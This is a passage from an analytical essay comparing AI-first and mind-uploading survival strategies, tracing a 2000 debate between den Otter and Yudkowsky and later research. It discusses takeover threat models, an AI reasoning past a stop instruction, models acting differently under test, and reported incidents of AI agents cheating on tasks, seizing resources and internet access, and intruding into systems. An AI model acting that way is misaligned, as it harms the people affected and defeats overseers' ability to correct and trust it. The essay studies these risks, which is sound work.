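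Den Otter suggested building between three and ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that a majority approved, like the multiple computers in airliners and the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky answered that a group of minds offers a designer nothing that a single mind can't. He dismissed the idea too quickly, because separate machines can catch each other's random faults, though they are much less help against a design mistake they all share. NASA guarded against such mistakes on the Shuttle with a fifth computer, which ran backup software written by a different company.

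They also argued about whether the Sysop would become selfish. Den Otter reasoned that a mind with any goal needs to survive, that survival requires control over its surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control. Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphic. He argued that humans are biased towards themselves because evolution selected individuals, and that an AI that had not evolved would be as likely to favour den Otter, or a quark, as itself. He also thought that even a small Power could build software that a bigger one couldn't break out of, so the Sysop would have nothing to fear from uploaded people.

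Yudkowsky replied that it would be absurd for an AI to kill humans as a precaution because they threatened its goal of protecting humans, but that the same logic might be valid for an AI whose goal was to make shoes. His defence of the Sysop therefore works only if its programmers succeed in giving it the right goal. An AI with almost any other goal would have den Otter's reason to get rid of people, even if it wasn't selfish and felt nothing about them.

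Both men liked one compromise, in which the AI would upload everyone, bring them to roughly the same level, and then shut down or merge with them. Yudkowsky had considered a version in which the AI paused before it was intelligent enough to discover an objective morality, and gave people thousands of subjective millennia to enjoy themselves. He rejected it because the AI would reason that it couldn't be sure pausing was right until it had upgraded a little further. An instruction to stop is therefore especially fragile, because an AI that wants to do the right thing can find a reason to ignore it.

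### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

About a year later Yudkowsky was still promoting the plan. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes a talk he gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference, in which he proposed a superintelligent system operator with absolute control over the world. But he was already turning to the question of how to make such a system friendly. In 2001 he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a long design for an AI that would treat its goals as possibly mistaken and help its programmers correct them. By 2008 he was saying that he had made a serious error when he was younger in believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out the right thing to do.

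Yudkowsky later lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In it he wrote that humanity was not going to solve, or even try very hard to solve, the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

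In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI similarly expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods and understanding.

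Yudkowsky still holds his premise from 2000 that people can't force an advanced mind to behave, but it now counts against his earlier optimism, because it means they can't correct a bad start. He no longer expects intelligence to lead every mind to good goals. In 2000 he imagined programmers writing the first instructions. Companies now train models on enormous amounts of data and reward the behaviour they want, and he and Soares argue that this gives an AI goals that nobody chose and nobody can reliably inspect. Momentum has therefore become a threat too, because if those goals persist, the result is the shoe factory.

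His new position is more consistent than the old one, but it still needs support at several points. A trained AI might acquire goals close enough to the intended ones, or developers might notice a problem while they can still fix it. Kraus's title fairly describes the main questions as unsettled. The book's title is more absolute than MIRI's published argument, which depends on the methods developers use.

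### Halting AI and enhancing people

Yudkowsky and MIRI now want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and MIRI has published a draft treaty alongside the book. In early 2024, MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not try to align superhuman AI at their present level of intelligence. They would like humanity to use a halt to enhance itself first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

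This is strikingly close to den Otter's plan, which Yudkowsky spent a year attacking. In March 2000 den Otter proposed holding AI back by persuading leading AI scientists and their funders of the danger, and he thought that outlawing a technology never stopped anything. MIRI instead wants a law that every major government enforces. Den Otter's aim was to save himself and his group, while MIRI wants enhanced people to make AI safe for everyone.

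The new plan also requires more trust in enhanced humans than Yudkowsky had in 2000, when he trusted them no more than machines. Anyone who wants enhanced people to decide how to build superintelligence must think they will usually keep human values, or at least that they are less risky to trust than a trained machine.

He told everyone to choose AI when he compared a 30% chance of personal survival through AI with 0.1% through uploading. He has since changed his mind, and if the chance that AI spares people is now below 0.1%, the same rule favours den Otter's uploads, provided nobody else builds AI first. A halt to AI development would provide the time, but it would have to last as long as uploading takes, which might be decades.

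Not all supporters of a slowdown share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) argued over where money and effort should go and convinced each other on many points. A person who wants to live could sensibly support both alignment research and a slowdown, since a slowdown gives alignment researchers more time to succeed and uploading a better chance of being ready.

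### The case that AI will spare people

Many researchers who build AI think Yudkowsky is much too pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He found it a close call whether he would rather rely on the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, or those of an average human, but said he would probably choose Claude. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent if alignment gets harder as models become more capable, and experience with today's models can't settle whether it does.

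In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gave probabilities for a similar view. He was about 90% sure that current AI tries to do what its developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, he thought there was about an 80% chance that this would continue through to early superintelligence, which puts the chance of both at about 72%. But he thought rare failures would leave more than a 10% risk of disaster even then, so this case contributes at most about 65 percentage points to the chance of survival.

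Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. It probably would, since slaves often have to do what their owners intend, but that doesn't show what they would do if they became more powerful than their owners. Good behaviour under supervision is some evidence of good motives, but weaker evidence when those being supervised have strong reasons to behave well.

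In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) offers a hopeful argument that doesn't require today's methods to work on a superintelligence. Prosaic alignment means aligning current kinds of models with ordinary training methods. AI aligned this way proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing too much harm, so a descendant a couple of generations later might solve alignment itself. People would need to keep the models trustworthy only until then. The solution would be hard to check, however, because no program can yet tell whether a proposed design would be safe for humanity, the way a computer can check every step of a proof, and a mistake might be fatal.

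### What current models show

Anthropic publishes the most detailed safety case for its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the company thought its safeguards only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

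Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't a full investigation.

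This finding is poor support for the AI-first strategy, though it is reassuring about current models. The main reason for thinking those models safe is that they aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Strong AI would be capable enough by definition, so that reason will disappear just when survival depends on it. A person choosing a strategy needs evidence about motives that will still apply to much more capable systems.

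Such evidence is hard to collect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its attempts to provoke bad behaviour. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can't realistically test how a model would respond to an opportunity to take over the world until it has a real one.

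Several incidents in 2026 bear on the old argument about selfishness. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), in a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe swarms of OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI agents also broke into other companies' systems in July. Den Otter predicted roughly this, a drive for control that comes from pursuing other goals. The incidents also weaken Yudkowsky's old reply that AIs don't evolve. Reward during training selects some behaviours over others, and models learn from text by humans, who have strong points of view.

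Other cases look less sinister. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were taking simulated security tests without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The models may have thought they were attacking a mock-up, which is mildly encouraging about their motives, but the error also shows how easily people can get containment wrong.

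None of this yields a precise probability. The incidents make it hard to defend a near-100% chance that strong AI spares people, and the ordinary usefulness of current models suggests that predictions of near-certain doom are overconfident. An estimate in Yudkowsky's old range is still reasonable, although his argument for it was not. For selfish readers, there is also the risk that an AI is perfectly aligned with its developers and does nothing for anybody else. The Sysop was supposed to serve everyone, but a company or government that controls a strong AI may not want it to.

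### Whether brain research speeds up AI

The earlier table assumes that work on uploading doesn't affect when AI arrives. Nick Bostrom questioned this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, explains that developers can copy the brain to different degrees. A very close copy is an emulation, but copying only a few key insights might produce an AI very unlike a human. An AI company needs only the useful part of what brain researchers discover, so it may finish its AI long before they can upload anyone. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked at MIRI, raised the same objection.

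If they are right, den Otter's donations could bring forward the strong AI he feared. Emulation researchers most need to learn how synapses change as a brain learns. That knowledge is also the most likely to spill over into AI research, because an AI company could profit from a rule that lets a machine learn as much as a human does from as few examples.

One reply is that AI companies have done very well without a map of anyone's brain. Current models use networks loosely inspired by neurons, but developers improve them mostly with more data, more computing power and better training. Experts already disagreed about brain emulation's role when Bostrom wrote. In a survey he conducted with Vincent Müller, 46% of participants at conferences on human-level AI picked brain emulation as a research approach that might contribute most to it. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers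 did, and so far they look closer to the truth.

Someone who only wants uploading to come first could also accept a little spillover. Suppose a programme brings uploading forward from 30 years away to 29. This makes uploading more likely to come first as long as the programme raises the yearly chance of strong AI by less than about a thirtieth of its previous value, for example from 10% to 10.3%. Brain emulation has a tiny budget compared with AI, so its spillover could well stay under that limit. But even with no spillover, the chance that uploading comes first in this example rises only from 4.2% to 4.7%.

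Donors can reduce the danger by choosing what to fund. Better microscopes, tissue preservation and surgical robots help uploading but are of little use to an AI company. This only works for a while, because turning a brain map into a running emulation eventually requires learning how synapses work. If scanning is the last technology to arrive, after the models and computers are ready, working emulations could appear suddenly. That would leave less time for anyone to turn the scans into a different kind of AI, but it would also give everyone else less warning.

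Bostrom also cautioned that getting emulation first doesn't remove the danger from AI. Someone will probably build strong AI later, so people who survive the arrival of uploads still face a second dangerous transition. Uploading first would still help if the uploads used the time to make AI safer, which is essentially what MIRI hopes enhanced humans would do.

Spillover from brain research to AI matters most under the policy MIRI now recommends, a halt to AI development. While companies race ahead, one more idea from neuroscience would probably make little difference to the date of strong AI. But if governments had stopped AI development for decades while brain research continued, such an idea might let a small group secretly build strong AI with far less computing power than the treaty's inspectors were looking for. A halt meant to allow time for enhancement would therefore have to include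 some control over what brain researchers publish.

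## Rivalry among the first uploads

Even if governments halted AI long enough for den Otter's group to be ready to upload before anyone had built a strong AI, its members would still have to survive one another. Yudkowsky put each member's chance of that at 0.1% at best. He derived this figure from an argument, unlike his 30% for the Sysop, so readers can check it step by step.

### Where the 0.1% comes from

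Yudkowsky compressed the argument into a few lines on 15 March 2000. It has four premises:

- An upload that improves itself gets better at improving itself, so a small lead grows and the group can't stay level.
- Attack beats defence, so the leader can destroy the others.
- The leader does destroy them.
- Every member is equally likely to become the leader.

Under the first three premises, only one member of a group of a thousand survives, and under the fourth, each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that person. Den Otter accepted the arithmetic but not the premises, answering, "If there can be only one, then you're right".

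The third premise is hard to reconcile with the coin flip both men accepted. If the coin flip applies to uploads as well as AIs, as Yudkowsky believed, a winner would have about an even chance of sparing the rest. Each member would then have a 50% chance of surviving because the winner is merciful, plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the winner in the other 50% of cases, or 50.05% in total.

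Yudkowsky's wording on the 15th allows for this. He wrote that if uploading made any difference compared with AI, it would be for only one human, and that a member's chance of "deriving any benefit" was at most 0.1%. So the 0.1% is what uploading adds if superintelligences are hostile. The day before, he had presented it as the whole chance of survival and compared it with 30% for the Sysop. If uploads and AIs are equally likely to be kind, he should have compared 30% for the Sysop with 30.07% for uploading.

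Yudkowsky had reasons to trust uploads less. He thought human minds were too messy to survive upgrading intact, and den Otter's group would consist of people who had joined to save themselves. But a group can choose its members, and in March 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that any organisation big enough to upload somebody would pick a known altruist over den Otter. He concluded that altruism was the best strategy even for a selfish person. If he was right, the members' chances weren't equal either, and den Otter's were below average.

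Den Otter himself supplied the best argument for the third premise. In his dispute with More, he reasoned that a superintelligence could entertain itself and build any help it needed, so other superintelligences would be worth nothing to it. Because they would also use up resources and might want to harm it, their value would be negative, and a rational being would limit their number. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would not need company. That alone would not be a reason to kill anyone, but if den Otter was also right about the resources and the possible harm, only fear would stop the winner from killing him.

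### Staying level

How much a head start matters depends on how fast uploads improve. Suppose one upload starts an hour before another. If ability doubles every month, the leader stays about 0.1% ahead. If it doubles every ten minutes, the leader stays 64 times as capable as the other.

The lead grows only if the doublings speed up. If the first takes 30 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader would in theory complete infinitely many in 60 days, when an upload one hour behind would have completed ten. In practice something would stop the leader, such as a shortage of hardware, and the other upload would catch up an hour later, so the head start would be fatal only if the leader could win a war within that hour.

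Yudkowsky called upgrading "an inherently runaway process". Upgrading might not require redesigning a mind. In June 1999 he noted that anyone who had uploaded one human could run that person faster.

Hardware would make this difficult today. A thousand uploads would need 10 million to 40 million H100 chips, by the LessWrong estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 per brain. An upload that tried to run ten times faster would need roughly ten times its share, and the other members would probably notice. But Hanson pointed out in 1994 that computers keep improving while uploading is delayed, so the later the first uploads arrive, the faster they can run and the cheaper they are to copy. If scanning takes another thirty years, a shortage of chips may no longer stop anyone. Plentiful hardware also helps AI, and Yudkowsky told den Otter that by the time anyone could run 6,000 people on one computer, other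 people's AI programs would already have taken off.

Den Otter wanted everyone to start at the same moment. He thought AIs without minds of their own might then keep the uploads evenly matched for a while, but eventually it would be "every upload for himself". He recommended that each person try an upgrade on a copy running at low speed, adopt it if the copy was all right, and then test the next one. This would make upgrading safer, but a thousand people's tests wouldn't all finish together, and anyone who tested carefully would fall behind someone who didn't.

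Even a very small group has this problem. In November 1999 Yudkowsky imagined upgrading himself as an upload and wanted three people involved: two who took turns modifying suspended versions and one unmodified person to supervise. He thought any of the three could probably seize power. He also offered to run den Otter's whole group through the machinery, start them simultaneously and walk away, or to join them as a judge who never upgraded himself, or to write an AI to do the judging. Den Otter liked the last idea and offered to help. In doing so, he accepted a referee that was more powerful than any member at the start, which is much of what he disliked about the Sysop.

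If the uploads share one computer, a referee can control everyone's speed, but whoever controls the computer can also delete everyone. If each upload has its own computer, it can defend itself, but nobody can stop it from speeding up. At some point the group has to move from the shared computer to separate ones, and Yudkowsky asked how it could do so without giving anyone the chance to speed up before the others or attack first.

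### Deterrence

Den Otter argued that the threat of mutual destruction should prevent a fight, because if it could work for "highly irrational monkeys", it should work for highly rational Powers.

On 15 March Yudkowsky had said that it wouldn't work for Powers at all. On the 26th he gave it a 20% to 40% chance, which depended on physics. Either defence would have to beat attack, or everyone would have to be able to detect an unstoppable attack in time to launch an unstoppable reply. He did not expect intelligence alone to produce a compromise, because a rational Power would have no reason to keep its word unless it faced a credible threat.

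Peace is harder to keep among many uploads than among a few. A thousand uploads form nearly half a million pairs, and peace has to hold in every pair. If each upload independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, the chance that nobody starts one is about 37% for a thousand uploads and 99% for ten. A small group also does better if peace fails, because one in ten survives a fight to the death among ten uploads, which matches the bottom of Yudkowsky's range for AI.

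Den Otter expected the group to be much smaller than a thousand. Yudkowsky answered that a smaller group would be less likely to get the technology. He was probably right, but in a fight to the death, members of a group of ten would be worse off than members of a group of a thousand only if their group were more than a hundred times less likely to get it.

Den Otter also said he would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior Power. Yudkowsky replied, "If you have to fight, you lose." Den Otter's ranking is correct, since a 0.1% chance of winning is better than none, but with odds this low, the likelihood of a fight matters far more than the choice of opponent.

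Yudkowsky thought the uploads would fight by default, because it would take only one point as they improved where either one upload pulled ahead or attack beat defence. But neither condition is enough by itself. He had said on 13 March that an absolute advantage for defence would keep everyone safe, and this would be true even if one upload were far ahead. If attack beats defence but the uploads are equals, the threat of retaliation can still deter them. A leader has to be able to strike without serious retaliation, though Yudkowsky is right that one such moment would be enough.

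### Back to a Sysop

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a group which took its own safety seriously would end up building a Sysop. On 13 March he reasoned that the members couldn't count on defence and had little to gain from a larger share of the Solar System, so they would want a peace treaty. They couldn't verify the motives of any human or upload chosen to enforce it, so they would design a new mind, the Sysop, for the job. It could protect them because, in his view, attack may beat defence in physical reality "but not in software". Sayke asked whether he could be the pact himself. Yudkowsky told him that nobody would trust him with it because he was "an agent, not a tool".

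The group would then be following the AI-first strategy, having spent extra years exposed to war and accidents. Yudkowsky later added that the group might never get to vote on it. The first member to get far enough would write a Sysop alone, for fear that another would do so first. Everyone else's survival would then depend on whom the builder told the Sysop to serve.

However, a Sysop built by uploads might be a better bet than one built by humans. More intelligent designers might succeed where people would fail, which is the hope behind MIRI's plan to enhance humans first, and den Otter would have had some say in the instructions. Yudkowsky thought this advantage was an illusion. He told den Otter in September 1999 that if any of den Otter's motives could survive the upgrade, people could use "the same pattern" to create a reliably benevolent Power.

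That doesn't follow for uploading itself. As Hanson says, a programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding it, and an upload could likewise carry over a person's motives without anyone understanding them. The argument is stronger for upgrading, because anyone who redesigns a mind and wants to keep its goals has to know how goals work, and that knowledge would also help build a Sysop.

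### Hanson's crowded economy

In Hanson's scenario no upload takes over, because he assumes that people can copy a brain long before they understand one well enough to redesign it. Uploads can run fast and copy themselves, but they can't make themselves much cleverer, so they compete for work.

His example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She, or a few people like her, would keep copying themselves until lawyers' wages fell to the lowest any of them would accept. Most other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of one person. Over many rounds of copying, the population would come to consist of capable people who value life even when it is hard or short.

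An early upload's survival would then depend mainly on money. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's computing costs $50,000. An upload with $1 million invested at 5% could pay for it indefinitely without working. One with no savings would have to compete for work with copies who would accept barely more than $50,000, and would lose the computer when it couldn't earn enough. Hanson thought a person who uploaded, owned capital and refrained from copying could be "effectively immortal". So Den Otter's advice to get rich is sound here too. Being early also helps, since billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs, but a latecomer with investments could still survive.

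Uploads face worse dangers than poverty. A thief who stole one copy of an upload could make millions more and run them as slaves, so Hanson expected uploads to be rather paranoid about security. He was less worried about war. By analogy, he argued that short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but they would wonder which group was next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people rather than upload on a spaceship and keep everyone else away with threats.

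Hanson left open whether uploads would favour attack or defence. His scenario ends when somebody learns to redesign minds substantially, and the rivalry Yudkowsky described could then begin. Uploads might have a long time to prepare before that, especially if they ran fast.

### Shulman's groups of copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copying would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to die for the group. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at peak alertness, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on the same hardware. Uploads that cared about their own survival would refuse deletion, get less work done, and in an unregulated market become unable to afford the hardware they ran on.

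These groups would also be much harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which can destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Selfish individuals would face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked, while a group of interchangeable copies would only have to replace some hardware. Den Otter's deterrence would work against such a group only if the victim could destroy nearly all of the group's stored copies and the means to run them. His own safety tests suggest that he saw copies as expendable, since he planned to terminate some of them or merge with them.

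But the same groups could also make peace more reliably. Shulman suggests that rival groups send joint teams of copies to inspect everyone for treaty violations. Any team member could raise the alarm, their messages to the outside would be short and public, and the teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. If more groups joined the treaty, it could produce a single world authority. The inspections would enforce a treaty without anyone having to trust a newly designed AI, which neither den Otter nor Yudkowsky had found a way to do. An early upload would need to belong to a group large enough to get a place on the inspection teams.

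In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are common in small teams but rare in nations, because they are hard to maintain as members adapt to different tasks. He thought property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains, and expected groups to become somewhat larger than today's at most. His argument is convincing for business but less so for war, since contracts between rival powers need someone to enforce them.

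The two scenarios may also happen in sequence. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says emulation is "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. A selfish upload would still have to get through the unstable period. In Shulman's version, the person whose brain becomes the template has the best prospects, though that person may exist as billions of copies that each last an afternoon.

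### What happens to the 0.1%

The table changes one part of Yudkowsky's argument at a time, starting from a group of a thousand. It covers only the danger from other uploads, not from failed procedures or strong AI.

| Change | Each member's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Nobody pulls ahead, and Yudkowsky's odds for an armed peace apply | 20% to 40% |
| Defence always beats attack | Close to 100% |
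| The winner is as likely as not to spare the rest | 50% |
| One member is ten times as likely to win as each of the others | 1% for that member, slightly under 0.1% for the others |
| The group has ten members | 10% |

More generally, if *s* is the chance of a lasting peace, *g* the chance that a winner spares the others when there is no peace, and *n* the number of uploads, each upload's chance of survival is *s* + (1 − *s*)(*g* + (1 − *g*)/*n*). With *g* at zero, a 1% chance of lasting peace raises each upload's chance from 0.1% to 1.1%. The 0.1% figure is therefore accurate only if a lasting peace and a winner sparing the others are both almost impossible.

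Yudkowsky thought den Otter's plan required so many unlikely things that peace was out of reach. But even if reaching a group of equal Powers took eight independent steps, each with an even chance, the chance of success would be 0.4%. A 30% chance of peace after that would add 0.12 percentage points, more than doubling the original figure. That increase hardly matters beside Yudkowsky's 30% for AI. The possibility of mercy matters much more, and he had no good reason to put it near zero while calling the motives of superintelligences a coin flip.

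### First wave or second

The chance that the first uploads would show mercy to everyone else also affects whether to upload early. Yudkowsky preferred the second wave, partly because he thought a rough, destructive scan would probably come before a perfect one. Den Otter wanted to be in the first wave, though he conceded that some of its members might choose to uplift the rest later.

If the procedure works 30% of the time for the first wave and 90% for the second, going first is better only when a member of the first wave is more than three times as likely to survive the rivalry as the people left behind are to receive help. If the chance of help is 50%, going first can't be better, because the chance of surviving the rivalry would have to exceed 150%. If the chance of help is 10%, the first wave needs more than a 30% chance of surviving, which is in the middle of Yudkowsky's range for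 an armed peace. Den Otter's hurry therefore makes sense only for someone who expects little goodwill from the winners but a fair chance of peace among them.

People waiting for the second wave have reason to care who goes first. Michael Lorrey, another list member, proposed screening candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter objected that the most dangerous candidates could trick the tests or bribe the examiners, and that even the kindest person might become a murderous Power after upgrading. Screening can't do much about how people change after upgrading, but it would still be better than den Otter's plan, which would largely choose the first uploads by wealth.

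His plan also called for human volunteers after the animal tests. He preferred people who didn't grasp the full potential of being uploaded, and suggested keen gamers. He didn't acknowledge that every successful volunteer would be a working upload before anyone in the group had started. He hoped to make the procedure reversible by leaving the brain intact and switching consciousness back and forth, but the volunteers would have to agree to go back. The group would then depend on the goodwill of people it had deliberately kept from knowing what they could become.

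## Whether the person survives

Beating the other uploads, or making peace with them, helps den Otter only if his upload is conscious and is him. Chalmers treats consciousness and identity as separate questions. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and is just as conscious. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies, so creating a conscious duplicate may not be a way to survive.

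Both doubts lower the chance of survival under any plan that ends in uploading. Suppose the procedure works 90% of the time, a working upload has an 80% chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload has a 70% chance of being the original person. The chance of survival is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Better engineering can raise only the first figure.

### Searle's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that doubt about machine consciousness makes uploading irrational for almost everyone. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace their brains with much faster electronics. Agar calls his argument Searle's wager because it starts from the possibility that John Searle is right about computers.

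Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he uses the book to work out which characters to write in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also manipulates symbols according to rules, doesn't understand anything either. Many philosophers of mind reject this conclusion, but Agar's argument requires only a reasonable chance that it is true.

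| | Computers can be conscious, and the upload is the same person | Computers cannot be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the biological brain | Long life with moderate enhancements | Long life with moderate enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | Longer life with radical enhancements | Death |

The form of Agar's argument comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so he has to show that a person who uploads has a lot to lose and not much to gain.

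Agar thinks candidates for uploading will have a lot to lose because medicine will already have made them very long-lived. He relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who expects new treatments to add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Agar expects this to happen before uploading because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain.

He argues that gaining vastly more by uploading is not vastly better, much as Yudkowsky argued about owning the Solar System. An enhanced biological person could live for centuries without disease and learn languages easily, and has few desires that only uploading could satisfy.

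Suppose death is worth 0, an enhanced biological life 100, and a successful upload 110. Agar's example of a confident person gives machine consciousness an 80% chance. For that person, uploading has an expected value of 0.8 × 110, or 88, which is less than 100, so staying biological is better. The two options are equally good when the chance of survival equals the value of staying biological divided by the value of a successful upload, which here is 100/110, or about 91%.

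| Value of a successful upload compared with staying biological | Break-even chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91% |
| 1.25 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 1% |

At 80%, the wager therefore fails if a successful upload is worth more than 1.25 times as much as staying biological. Backups alone might make it worth that much. A person who never ages but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year will live about 2,000 years on average. An upload with backups might live longer. If accidents destroy copies independently, any fixed number of copies will eventually all be lost at once. But *Indefinite survival through backup copies* proves that there is a chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows logarithmically with time, at a high enough rate. Backups help only if a restored copy is the same person.

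The last row of the table fits a dying person who has one year left and could have a hundred as an upload. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone who is terminally ill. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, is more doubtful than Agar that anyone could know whether the person survives. He argues that people know which experiences are theirs but not what makes them theirs, so nobody can tell whether an upload's experiences would be theirs. He still concludes that a dying person should probably upload, because they have nothing to lose.

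### Levy's reply

Agar had written that the wager required only a nonzero chance that Searle was right. The philosopher Neil Levy (2011) objected in the journal *AI & Society* that a rule against doing anything that might be fatal forbids too much for anyone to live by. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), his examples include crossing the road and getting the partial brain implants that Agar recommends, since replacing even one part of the brain might end consciousness. Levy added that uploading was probably less likely to be fatal than Agar thought.

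Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is still large enough to make uploading irrational. When well-informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with us, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar imagined an all-knowing being who offers people a small sum of money if their main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take that bet.

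Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. The restatement is also misleading because the prize is so small. When winning adds almost nothing to a person's life, the break-even chance of surviving is close to 100%, so refusing is sensible even for someone who is 99% sure of surviving. We can't infer from this case whether to refuse when the prize is another thousand years.

Levy also objected, as IEET explains it, that Agar measures the loss by what long-lived people of the future would give up, but the gain by what unenhanced people want today. A multimillionaire may hardly notice a million pounds that would impress someone with little money. Similarly, people who already have moderate enhancements may want the radical ones much more than we do. Agar replied that a vastly expanded mind might lose its individuality and have values that no human would recognise.

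Levy was right that Agar needed actual probabilities. Once the table includes them, the wager is an ordinary comparison that can favor either choice. The case against uploading is strongest for a healthy person who can expect centuries of biological life, which nobody can yet. A person in 2026 who will die within a few decades has much less to lose, and should accept much worse odds if uploading becomes available in time.

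### Whether gradual replacement keeps a person conscious

Chalmers uses gradual uploading to argue that uploads would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that behave exactly the same way. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded gradually, the person might lose all hearing or see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, so he concludes consciousness would most probably remain throughout.

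Agar takes the fading possibility more seriously. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease, which people often notice only when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone with perfect artificial replacements would have no such failures, and so might not notice that their mind was shrinking. He also doubts that tests would help. If surgeons replaced the parts of the brain that do arithmetic, the patient would still become aware of the right answer and say it, whether or not the implant was thinking.

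Chalmers has the more plausible account, but he assumes that people would notice a large change in their own experience. If Searle is right, they might not, because the artificial parts would produce the same reports whatever the person felt. Chalmers's argument is a good reason to raise the 80%, but not to 100%. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, sees little reason to expect an exact functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences, or any at all.

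Gradual uploading doesn't avoid this danger, because it ends with the same kind of machine. Agar's wager explicitly covers it, and he counts the upload as complete once electronics do most of the mind's work. The advantage of a gradual process is that a person can stop early, and Agar expects people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision.

People who have already uploaded couldn't settle the question either, since an unconscious upload would also insist that it was conscious. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, adds that believing in uploading gives people an evolutionary advantage even if the belief is false. In his example, from a Greg Egan novel, people who refuse to upload die when radiation sterilises the Earth, leaving nobody to disagree with the believers' uploads. A future full of contented uploads is therefore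 weak evidence that the original people survived.

### Gradual uploading against scanning

Den Otter thought scanning "utterly useless from the individual's point of view" because of what he called the copy paradox. Chalmers illustrates the problem by imagining a man named Dave whose brain is scanned without being harmed. Afterwards there is a biological Dave and a digital one, and most people would say the biological one is Dave. If so, it's hard to see how killing him could turn the digital one into Dave. One reply is that Dave survives as both, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into separate bodies.

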